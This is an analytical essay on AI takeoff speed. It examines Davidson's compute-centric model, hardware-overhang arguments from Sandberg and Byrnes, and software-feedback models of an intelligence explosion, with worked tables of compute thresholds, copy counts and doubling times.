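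The boost grows as AI takes over more tasks. In Davidson's best-guess simulation, it shortens takeoff from about 12 years to about five, a speedup of roughly 2.5 times. A short calculation with the minimum boost gives the same speedup. If the automated share rises evenly from 20% to 100% as effective compute crosses the gap, the share left to people falls from 80% to zero and averages 40%. The time each step takes is proportional to the share left to people, so the crossing takes 40% of the time it would without AI. With the maximum boost, it would take about 13%.

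The calculation and the simulation agree partly by luck, because the calculation leaves out factors with opposite effects. The rising difficulty of research and the diminishing gains from more researchers slow the simulation down, while the tendency of research tasks to be automated earlier than others speeds it up. Still, the calculation shows that a speed-up of this size is possible without billions of AI researchers, provided only that AI keeps pace with people on the tasks it has taken over and that people move to the rest.

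### From a wider gap to an earlier date

The factor of 2.5 is enough to show why a wider gap brings AGI sooner. Suppose that effective compute grows at a constant rate until AI reaches the 20% threshold, and 2.5 times as fast from there to AGI:

> years to arrival = (distance to AGI − gap) ÷ rate + gap ÷ (2.5 × rate)
>
> takeoff time = gap ÷ (2.5 × rate)

Suppose AGI is 12 orders of magnitude away and developers cover half an order of magnitude a year until they reach the 20% threshold. With a gap of two orders of magnitude between the threshold and AGI, they reach the threshold after 20 years and AGI 1.6 years later. With a gap of five, they reach the threshold after 14 years and AGI four years later. The larger gap makes takeoff 2.4 years longer, but AGI arrives after 18 years instead of 21.6. With no gap, takeoff would be instantaneous, but AGI would take 24 years because AI would never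 have helped to develop it.

The direction of this result doesn't depend on the exact factor. A wider gap brings AGI sooner if partial automation speeds up progress at all, and otherwise doesn't change the date. The result therefore also depends on whether Yudkowsky's doubt about weaker AI is right. If AI on the way to AGI is nearly useless for research and attracts little money, a longer takeoff barely brings AGI sooner.

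Davidson's report calls an input "aggressive" if it makes takeoff faster, which makes this result easy to misread. A narrow gap is aggressive in this sense, even though it delays AGI. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* calls the relationship counterintuitive and advises him to point it out wherever it comes up, including in the comparison of aggressive and conservative scenarios.

Davidson shows the effect of the feedback by comparing his dates with those from Cotra's biological anchors.

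| Full-automation requirement (FLOP) | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Biological anchors: transformative AI | Full Takeoff Model: full automation | Shift that Davidson lists (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 | 8 |

The last row lists a shift of eight years, but its dates are 12 years apart, so one of its three figures must be wrong. The comparison also understates the shift in every row, because full automation is a harder target than the transformative AI that Cotra forecast. Davidson attributes about six years of the shift to AI that speeds up research and economic growth before AGI, and about two years to faster growth in spending on the largest training run. Other changes to the model make the date later.

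The table shows that the feedback makes the arrival date less sensitive to the requirement, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the gap, because the requirement also rises from row to row. Raising the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP delays Cotra's date by 19 years and Davidson's by 12. Whichever figure in the last row is wrong, Davidson's delay is at least three years shorter than Cotra's. This is partly because the 20% threshold rises much less than the requirement. With the gaps in the table, the threshold rises by three orders of magnitude, from 10³⁰ to 10³³ FLOP, while the requirement rises by six.

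### Thresholds for the easiest tasks

The Full Takeoff Model's code interpolates between the compute thresholds for automating 20% and 100% of tasks, and it extrapolates from the same two numbers below 20%. Each threshold therefore lies below the full automation requirement by its own fixed multiple of the gap between those two numbers. The next table shows what happens if a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than she had thought, but doesn't change her view of the 20% threshold.

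| Share of tasks | Distance below the full-automation requirement | Threshold with a requirement of 10³⁶ and a gap of 4 | Threshold with a requirement of 10³⁹ and a gap of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 0.57 × gap | 5 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 20% | 1 × gap | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 1.21 × gap | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 1.36 × gap | 4 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁹ |

Making the hardest tasks harder lowers the threshold for automating 5% of tasks about twelvefold, even though the forecaster has learnt nothing about easy tasks. The model sets the investors' wake-up at 6% of tasks, so this change alone makes it come about two and a half years sooner.

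Wake-up can come sooner even if the forecaster raises the compute thresholds for both 20% and full automation. If the full-automation threshold rises from 3 × 10²⁹ to 10³³ FLOP and the gap between the two widens from two orders of magnitude to five, the 20% threshold rises from 3 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. But the threshold for 6% automation falls from about 7 × 10²⁶ to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Davidson ties the thresholds together because tasks that lie close together in difficulty above 20% may well lie close together below 20% too. This is plausible for a forecaster who is unsure how much tasks vary in general, but it doesn't fit one who has learnt something specific about the hardest tasks, for instance that they need practice in simulated environments that uses a lot of compute, while language models can still handle the easy ones. For her, the earlier wake-up results from a flaw in the extrapolation.

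An alternative rule avoids the flaw by setting the thresholds for less than 20% of tasks at fixed fractions of the 20% threshold, so that they no longer depend on how hard the hardest tasks are. With this rule, making the hardest tasks 1,000 times harder leaves the wake-up date unchanged, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of the 8.6 in the original model.

The rule also matters in the opposite case, where a new technique takes AI from 20% to 100% of tasks with almost no additional compute. The requirement then falls to 10³² FLOP and the gap almost disappears. In the original model, investors wake up three years later than in Davidson's best guess, so AGI arrives only a little more than one year sooner. With the alternative rule, the wake-up date doesn't move and AGI arrives 3.4 years sooner, about two years earlier than under the original rule.

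The trade-off between early arrival and fast takeoff remains after this correction. If the requirement for full automation is fixed, a wider gap lowers the 20% threshold by definition, so AI starts to help sooner under either rule. The original extrapolation only exaggerates the effect. Widening the gap by one order of magnitude lowers the wake-up threshold by 1.33 orders of magnitude under the original rule and by one under the alternative.

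The spacing of the early thresholds also has an error with the opposite effect. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expects the distance from about 1% to 20% of tasks to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but the code makes the distance from 0% to 20% only half as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. Correcting this would make AI useful at lower levels of compute and bring AGI forward by a little over two years.

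### Other causes of a slow takeoff

Davidson sometimes makes the general claim that, if the difficulty of AGI is fixed, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier. This is true in his model when takeoff is slower because the gap is wider. But takeoff can also be slow because AI research depends heavily on tasks that AI can't yet do, or because firms struggle to fit AI into their work. These obstacles also delay AGI.

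They may also be more likely when the gap is wide. If many tasks remain hard to automate long after the first 20% have been automated, output on the easy tasks may be a poor substitute for work on the hard ones. To test this in the Full Takeoff Model, one can keep the requirement unchanged, widen the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven, lower ρ in research from −0.5 to −1.25, and remove the option of giving AI more time to think instead of more training. Takeoff is then slower and AGI arrives later than in Davidson's best guess.

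This example uses one set of values, which someone might reject. But it shows that the trade-off holds when the gap changes and everything else stays constant, not for all evidence that suggests a slower takeoff. Evidence that easy tasks are easier than expected, with hard tasks as hard as before, fits this condition well. But if the evidence is that scarce data is holding back the automation of hard tasks, investors might lose interest while they wait, so more than the gap could change even if a forecaster keeps her estimate of the compute requirement.

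### Which uncertainty decides the sign

The four invented cases below use the factor of 2.5 to illustrate how a wider gap makes AGI arrive earlier but takeoff slower, while a lower compute requirement usually makes AGI arrive earlier and takeoff faster. In these cases, AGI is either six or 12 orders of magnitude beyond the largest existing training run, the gap is either two or five orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year before the 20% threshold.

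| Case | Distance to AGI | Gap | Years until AGI | Takeoff time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low requirement, narrow gap | 6 | 2 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Low requirement, wide gap | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| High requirement, narrow gap | 12 | 2 | 21.6 | 1.6 |
| High requirement, wide gap | 12 | 5 | 18 | 4 |

Whether early arrival goes with slow or fast takeoff depends on what a forecaster is unsure about. If she knows the requirement and is unsure only about the gap, arrival is earlier when takeoff is slower: six years with a four-year takeoff, compared with 9.6 years with a 1.6-year takeoff. If she is unsure about the requirement, and thinks that a low one comes with a narrow gap, she compares the first row with the last. Arrival then takes 9.6 years with a 1.6-year takeoff and 18 years with a four-year takeoff, so it is earlier when takeoff is faster.

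Someone unsure about both the compute requirement and the gap has to weigh all four cases. If the cases are equally likely, early arrival is weakly associated with slow takeoff, with a correlation of about −0.3 between years until AGI and takeoff time. If the first and last rows have a combined probability of 80%, the correlation is about +0.35. It changes sign when the combined probability is about 65%. In this example, early arrival and fast takeoff go together only if a low requirement makes a narrow gap considerably more likely.

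The arithmetic leaves out other ways a low requirement could shorten takeoff, such as leaving more room to raise the share of the world's chips used in one training run. Including them would lower the 65%. In Davidson's simulations, the requirement is also far more uncertain than the gap, and he correlated the two. As a result, early arrival goes with fast takeoff overall, even though a wider gap on its own slows takeoff and brings full automation sooner.

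The third row has the latest arrival, because developers have far to go and get little help from AI until near the end. Davidson draws the same conclusion from his own model. He thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2060 unless the requirement is large and the gap is narrow, although poor returns to hardware and software research could also delay it.

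## The view that spare hardware makes takeoff fast

In Davidson's simulations, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff, but an older argument links fast takeoff to late arrival. If researchers have enough computing power for AGI but lack an essential idea, the world's hardware keeps improving while they search for it. The longer they search, the more copies of the first AGI they can run when they succeed. A stock of computing power much larger than advanced AI needs when it first becomes possible is called a hardware overhang.

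Takeoff in this argument mostly means the period after human-level AI, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, rather than the years between 20% and 100% automation. A late discovery could shorten both periods, because one new idea might take AI most of the way from partial to full automation at once, and the spare hardware would then speed up whatever follows.

### Hardware that accumulates during the search

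*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from several AI researchers' forecast that cheap hardware would exceed the brain's processing power within several decades, and that software for human-level AI would follow within another two decades. On this forecast, human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, because people could build a fast computer without knowing how to program a mind.

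Sandberg (2010) concedes much of this in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the argument. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but in many fields the link was weak, and better software often brought larger jumps. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without a comparable rise in machine intelligence. Sandberg suspects that AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to finish before they can plan the next ones. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

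He then asks how much hardware will exist when the first human-level AI appears. If hardware is the limit, that AI will use nearly everything its developers can afford, leaving little for extra copies, and the intelligence explosion can at first go no faster than hardware grows. If software is the limit, hardware will have improved well beyond what one human-level AI needs, and developers can immediately run many copies, or faster or larger versions. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, argues that biological minds run at a fixed rate but software can move to faster machines, so an AI delayed by its software might think far faster than people from the start.

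Sandberg uses "singularity" to mean the arrival of AI that sets off an intelligence explosion. He concludes that an early singularity would begin gradually and a late one would be sharp, and he finds it hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth.

In Davidson's simple model, chip spending and FLOP per dollar together add 47% a year, compounded continuously, so the computing power bought each year grows about 110-fold in ten years. If developers could run ten million copies of an AGI when hardware first becomes sufficient, a ten-year wait for the missing idea would let them run about 1.1 billion, and a 20-year wait about 120 billion. This assumes that hardware keeps growing at the same rate while AI disappoints its investors, which is doubtful.

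The argument also depends on why AGI is late. Sandberg treats the hardware AGI needs as roughly known and the date of the insight as uncertain, so a later insight means more spare hardware. Davidson treats the compute requirement as the main uncertainty. If AGI comes late because it takes 10³⁹ FLOP to train, developers will have been short of compute all along, and the delay creates no overhang in Sandberg's sense.

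Sandberg's case for a gradual start assumes that an AI which strains its developers' budget leaves them with little hardware for copies. That would be true if most of the budget went to running the AI. But with current methods, training takes far more computation than running one copy, and once training ends, the developers can use the same hardware to run many copies.

### How many copies the training hardware could run

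Dividing the training compute by the length of the training run gives the speed of the hardware. Dividing that speed by what one copy needs gives the number of copies:

> copies = training compute in FLOP ÷ (training time in seconds × FLOP per second for one copy)

Davidson guesses that an AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run, both with 2020 algorithms. If training takes 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, the training hardware performs 10²⁹ FLOP per second, which is enough to run ten trillion copies of the AGI. For comparison, he estimates that tens of thousands of people work on software for the most advanced AI systems.

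If full automation requires less training compute, the result depends on whether the system also takes less compute to run. Davidson uses a rule of thumb that a network ten times as large may take 100 times the training compute, because it also needs about ten times the data. Running it takes only about ten times as much compute, so the compute needed to run one copy rises with the square root of the training compute.

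| Full-automation requirement (FLOP) | Copies if each needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second | Copies if smaller systems are cheaper to run |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 10³³ | 10 billion | 300 billion |
| 10³⁰ | 10 million | 10 billion |
| 10²⁸ | 100,000 | 1 billion |

At 10²⁸ FLOP, the two assumptions differ by a factor of 10,000. Which one fits better depends on why the requirement is low. A short horizon in Cotra's sense, meaning quick feedback during training, reduces the compute needed for training but leaves the network as large as before, so each copy still needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The last column fits better if the requirement is low because a network much smaller than Cotra assumed would be enough.

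This also determines whether the first AGI could take over all cognitive work at once. Suppose that would take three billion copies, roughly one for each worker in the world. If every copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the training hardware can run that many only if training AGI requires at least 3 × 10³² FLOP. If smaller systems need less compute to run, about 10²⁹ FLOP is enough.

The calculation assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training and the compute needed to run each copy by the same factor. By the time developers reach 10³⁶ FLOP of effective compute, much of it will come from better algorithms, so they will own less hardware than they would need without them. If those algorithms have cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 1,000 but haven't cut the compute needed to run a copy, developers could run ten billion copies rather than ten trillion. The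 number of copies also depends on how long training takes. Developers who finish the same training in 12 days instead of four months need ten times as much hardware, and can afterwards run ten times as many copies on it.

Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of copies. Copies working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and they need computing power for experiments as well as to run. Davidson's model allows at most about 20% of the world's compute to run AI systems for software research. That share of the 100,000 copies in the bottom row is 20,000, no more than the number of human researchers already in the field. This fits his doubt that an AGI that takes less than 10²⁸ FLOP to train would speed up research much.

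At his median requirement, he does not have this doubt and expects the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency after AGI to take a month or less. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought also finds it plausible that such copies could keep accelerating progress even with constant hardware.

### Few copies or many

A low compute requirement can therefore slow takeoff or speed it up. If developers train AGI as soon as they have enough compute, a lower requirement means they will own less hardware then and can run fewer copies. Takeoff may then be slower after AGI, even if the narrower gap made it faster before.

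If developers already have far more hardware than they need to train AGI, they can run many copies of it, however high or low the training requirement is. Suppose a new idea suddenly lets them train AGI with 10²⁸ FLOP, when they own enough hardware for a four-month run of 10³¹ FLOP. If each copy uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, they can run 100 million copies, instead of the 100,000 they could run with only enough hardware for a four-month run of 10²⁸ FLOP. They could also train the system in under three hours, if they can split the work among that many chips, and try out improved versions several times a day. These advantages depend on how far the available hardware exceeds the requirement when AGI becomes possible, not just on how low the requirement is.

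OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in favour of early arrival. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he argued that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. According to a passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum discussion of the essay, many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff, partly because early arrival would probably mean less of a compute overhang.

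A commenter in that discussion objects that very early arrival could mean a larger overhang. Developers in 2023 could still greatly increase their spending, so an AGI that arrived soon would appear while they were using only a small part of the hardware they could have bought. In Davidson's model, this same unused hardware lets developers raise the largest training run's share of the world's chips. Another commenter thinks Altman was instead making a comparison with a world where everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years. Hardware would improve so much in that time that AGI might then run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

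These two commenters describe different reserves of hardware. The first is chips that already exist but do other work, and it shrinks as AI companies buy or rent more of them. The second is chips that manufacturers will make before AGI arrives, and it grows each year that hardware improves and AI developers don't use the improvement. Early arrival reduces only the second reserve. Davidson expected the first to shrink steadily until 2030, so by his numbers it would be largest if AGI arrived soon after Altman wrote.

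The reply to the second commenter describes two ways AGI could take ten years. Researchers might work on it throughout, or stop for ten years and then build it almost immediately. AGI arrives at about the same time either way, but continuous work uses new hardware as it appears, while a stop lets unused hardware accumulate. A late date therefore implies a large overhang only if something other than compute caused the delay, such as a missing idea or a pause in research. A third participant points out that Altman later sought funding for chip manufacturing, which would increase the available compute and so fits poorly with worrying about overhang.

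### Byrnes's missing algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects full automation to need very little compute and takeoff to be sudden. He thinks large language models will never become AGI, meaning AI that could, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expects researchers to find a different kind of learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain.

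His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and repeats one basic structure about 100 million times. The design is simple enough to fit in the genome, and without modification it has produced farming, science and computers. Nobody knows how it works, so researchers still have at least one powerful learning algorithm to discover.

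Byrnes guesses that a human-level AGI of this kind would need about as much hardware as one gaming graphics processor, both to learn from scratch and to run at human speed. He estimates that training it would take less than a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of that year's largest training run is about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

This figure isn't directly comparable with Davidson's 10³⁶, because on Byrnes's view perhaps no amount of compute would have been enough with 2020 algorithms. If he is right, the arrival equation from the compute-based models can't give a date, because developers have had enough compute for years and still need an idea. Byrnes guesses that AGI will take another 5 to 25 years. A very low requirement in his sense therefore makes takeoff fast without making AGI arrive early.

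The formula for copies would also be misleading here, because a system that one graphics processor can both train and run leaves its developers with hardware for about one copy. The overhang consists of all the other chips in the world, which Byrnes expects to be enough for hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs. Lohn's estimate for 2022 makes that number plausible, since it implies that the world's separate graphics processors could perform about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, enough for six million copies if each needs 10¹⁴. If that capacity grew by 47% a year, as in the earlier example, it could run 300 million copies by about 2030, though developers would still have to rent, buy or seize the chips.

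Byrnes has another reason to expect a sudden takeoff, besides the number of AGIs that spare hardware could run. He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, which he defines as AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all areas. He expects this to take at most two calendar years, and he doesn't rule out that it could happen within a single training run. In *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

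Byrnes bases this on how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful early, but it is unclear how they can go far beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to build its understanding from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Most of the developers' work on AlphaZero went into getting it to the level of a skilled player, and getting it far beyond that took little more. He thinks that any obstacle that could stop a brain-like AI short of superintelligence would already have stopped it from becoming useful.

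He describes the difference with a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

> rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. Forecasters who expect language models to take off quickly usually assume that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI's contribution to research raises optimisation power even faster. Byrnes assumes that recalcitrance will be low once someone finds the right algorithm, so takeoff would be sharp even if AI never helped to improve itself.

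One objection, suggested by Christiano's view of takeoff, is that before AI reaches human level, developers could use speed, size and large numbers of copies to make up for what it lacks. Weaker versions would then become useful first, and progress would be more gradual. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff needs some obstacle that is slow to remove and that allows impressive AI but not superintelligence, and he can't think of one. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* finds Byrnes's specific arguments unconvincing and thinks that much of Christiano's reasoning applies to any kind of AI, not only to language models.

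Byrnes also considers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could be extremely profitable, but points out that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, came much later than they could have.

The cortex is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists, but weaker evidence about how efficiently people's first working version would use hardware or how quickly they could improve it. If the first version needed 1,000 times as much computation per copy as Byrnes expects, the same chips would run hundreds of thousands of copies instead of hundreds of millions. Byrnes thinks researchers will remove most of the inefficiency while the work is still obscure, because nobody would wait a year for a training run that a few months of engineering could make much faster.

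Astral Codex Ten judges that progress has so far stayed measurable in effective compute, which better fits the other half of Sandberg's argument. As long as this continues, AI developers will use new hardware as it arrives, and little spare hardware will accumulate. Byrnes doesn't dispute that language models have improved this way, so their past progress can't show whether a different algorithm will overtake them.

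### Longer thinking in place of more training

Developers can also use spare hardware before they have trained an AGI. A system often performs better with more computation per problem, for example by writing many answers, evaluating them and submitting the best. OpenAI found that choosing among 100 solutions to a mathematics problem helped as much as making the model 30 times as large. Training the larger model would take 30 times the compute if the amount of data stayed the same, and about 900 times under Davidson's rule that data grows in proportion to model size.

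A smaller training run might therefore be enough for full automation if each system does more computation per task. In Davidson's example, developers train a system with 10³⁴ FLOP, although training AGI requires 10³⁶. Their hardware could run 100 billion AGIs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each, but the weaker system needs perhaps 100 times as much computation to do the same work, so they get the output of one billion AGIs.

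The next table extends the example by assuming that each tenfold cut in training takes ten times as much thinking to offset.

| Training run (FLOP) | AGIs the hardware could run | Output after the extra thinking, in AGIs |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 10³⁵ | 1 trillion | 100 billion |
| 10³⁴ | 100 billion | 1 billion |
| 10³³ | 10 billion | 10 million |

Each tenfold cut in training compute reduces output by a factor of 100, because the developers own a tenth of the hardware and each unit of work needs ten times as much of it. This tradeoff brings full automation sooner but with far fewer copies. It is also less useful when the training requirement is low. If AGI requires 10³⁰ FLOP to train and each copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run, cutting training compute by two orders of magnitude leaves the output of only 1,000 AGIs.

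Davidson thinks the exchange could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. In his best-guess simulation, it brings the arrival date forward by about five years. This figure depends on how fast effective compute grows. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a reduction of one to three orders of magnitude brings arrival forward by two to six years. If it grows roughly tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's data, the same reduction brings arrival forward by only one to three years.

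Davidson wrote in his draft report that experiments supported an exchange over a few orders of magnitude, while theory seemed to support it almost indefinitely. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* disputes the claim about theory with a theoretical model in which the exchange works for at most about three orders of magnitude. The reviewer also objected that Davidson had left the exchange switched off in the draft, even though the results were very sensitive to it and developers would almost certainly use it.

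Developers have since made it a standard method. From 2024 they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, to train language models to reason at length before they answer. This supports Davidson's assumption that developers would use more runtime compute to gain capability, but it doesn't show how much they can gain on work where nobody can easily check the answer. Longer reasoning also makes each copy more expensive to run. If human-level work takes 100 times as much reasoning per task as a forecaster assumed, the same hardware does a hundredth as much of it. Training is a one-off cost, but a company pays for this reasoning every time it uses the system, so a capable model could exist for some time before it is cheap enough to replace most workers.

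The exchange can also shorten takeoff as Davidson measures it, because developers have more spare runtime compute near full automation than at the 20% threshold, so longer thinking brings full automation forward by more than it brings forward the start of takeoff. Suppose that automating all cognitive tasks takes three billion copies, automating 20% takes 600 million, and only the training hardware is available to run them. If full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP of training, developers can run over 3,000 times as many copies as they need, enough to cut the training run by almost 1.8 orders of magnitude. At the 20% threshold of 10³² FLOP, they can run fewer than twice as many as they need if each copy uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and can cut training by only 0.1 orders of magnitude. The gap between the two training requirements shrinks from four orders of magnitude to about 2.4. If the smaller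 system needs less compute to run, developers can cut training by about 1.1 orders of magnitude at the lower threshold, and the gap shrinks only to about 3.3.

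## The view that software progress sets takeoff speed

The amount of spare hardware determines how many AI researchers a developer can run at first. How fast takeoff goes from there depends largely on how hard it is to keep finding better algorithms. AI that can do all AI research can improve its own algorithms, which lets the same hardware run more or better AI researchers. This software feedback loop doesn't require new chips, so it could run much faster than a loop that depends on building factories.

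On this view, once AI takes over AI research, takeoff speed depends on how well research effort turns into better algorithms, regardless of whether training the first such system took 10²⁸ or 10³⁶ FLOP. The compute needed for full automation would still affect when that system arrives, but it would be little help in predicting how fast takeoff is afterwards.

### When the loop accelerates

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the loop with imaginary AI researchers that write papers. At first there is one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, two AIs need three months for it. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling. But if the second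 doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in six weeks, and progress speeds up.

Software returns (*r*), the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency gained from each doubling of cumulative research input, determine which of these happens:

> algorithmic efficiency ∝ (cumulative research input)^r

Doubling efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. If *r* is 1, for example, cumulative research has to rise from one unit to two, four and then eight, so successive doublings take one, two and four units of new research.

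With fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. If their output grows in proportion to their number, they do the next batch of research twice as fast:

> time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Successive doublings take less time if *r* is above 1, because the ratio is then below 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. In the example with papers, *r* is about 0.6 if the number of papers triples with each doubling, and about 1.7 if it rises by 50%.

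The next table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days and that *r* and the amount of hardware stay constant.

| r | First doubling (days) | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 40 | 54 | 73 | 98 | 296 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 24 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 100 |

Even with *r* at 0.7, efficiency improves 32-fold in ten months. Forethought guesses that this is roughly how fast the best AI systems improve today with the help of more hardware and higher spending. With *r* at 1.5, doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 145 days. That can't happen, so *r* must eventually fall as algorithms approach the best that a fixed amount of hardware allows.

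### How much progress fits into a year

The table assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, drop this assumption by adding a second parameter, *p*:

> time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here *p* is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. Their median is 0.3, so doubling the researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. They get this figure by multiplying two factors. The first is 0.6, because people or AIs working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The second is 0.5, because they expect progress to depend equally on research labour and on compute for experiments.

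The threshold is still *r* = 1, but passing it matters less in the short run. With *p* at 0.3, the five doublings take 181 days if *r* is 0.7 and 131 days if it is 1.5, instead of 296 and 100. The difference grows if the loop continues for longer. At constant *r*, 20 doublings would take over four years if *r* is 0.7 and 11 months if it is 1.5.

The other important number is how much faster progress becomes when AI first takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. In their model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers they cite estimated that overall AI progress would be two to 20 times as fast, which implies about ten times for software alone. To be cautious,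 Davidson and Houlden use a range of two to 32, with a median of eight.

They count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies. They think software has recently doubled every three months by this measure, so an eightfold speed-up would shorten the first doubling to about 11 days. Their median estimate for *r* is 1.2, and *r* falls as algorithms improve.

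They conclude that, with no additional hardware, the loop has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. For comparison, going from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 took three years. These estimates are very rough, and they call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### Research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides AI research into coding and research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. It simulates three stages:

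1. AI improves until it can do all of a leading developer's coding.
2. Its research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher, and people are no longer needed for AI research.
3. AI continues to improve itself, possibly as far as superintelligence. The project defines this as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

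In most of the simulations, software accounts for most of the progress towards AGI. Research taste becomes more important after the first stage because faster coding helps less and less once developers run short of compute for experiments, and better taste gets more out of each experiment.

The project therefore examines whether taste alone could sustain an accelerating loop, without further gains from coding or hardware. This depends on how quickly taste improves as AI becomes more capable, and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the median case, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the last, which matches an *r* of about 0.8 in the simple formula. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations.

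Davidson and Houlden put the chance of acceleration at about 60%. The two models measure progress differently, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the models differ on whether the loop is more likely to speed up or slow down.

A loop that slows down on its own can still produce a fast takeoff if hardware keeps growing. The AI Futures Project includes hardware growth in its model, while Davidson and Houlden leave it out. With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60%, mainly because AI might also automate chip production and much of the economy. In the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the same transition took about a year, as he explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland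 on AI 2027*.

In other simulations the loop slows to a stop, and AI reaches superintelligence only after developers obtain more compute. Takeoff speed then depends on hardware growth as well as software returns.

### Before AI takes over AI research

The software feedback loop can't reach full speed while people still do essential parts of the research. How long that period lasts depends on how much more capable AI has to become to replace them, so the gap still affects takeoff speed. In the AI Futures Model, for example, the second stage is shorter if AI already has good research taste when it automates coding.

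In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, which measures AI capabilities, forecasts when AI will automate AI research. METR doesn't use the model to forecast how fast takeoff will be afterwards, because the model doesn't distinguish between coding and research taste.

METR also criticises how the AI Futures Model sets its date for full coding automation. The model estimates the effective compute required by extrapolating AI's time horizon, the length of the coding tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Changing one parameter, which determines whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially, can move the date from 2028 to 2049. If takeoff speed depended only on software returns, this 21-year difference would not affect it.

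They would affect takeoff time measured from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks if the gap also changed. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year until one order of magnitude of the gap remains, when AI takes over all AI research. Developers then cross the rest of the gap with better algorithms alone. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training efficiency now doubles about every six months. Each doubling in this last stretch takes that time divided by the speed-up in the first column.

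| Speed-up when AI takes over research | Time for the last order of magnitude | Takeoff time with a gap of 4 (years) | Takeoff time with a gap of 2 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 months | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 times | 2.5 months | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 32 times | 19 days | 3.1 | 1.1 |

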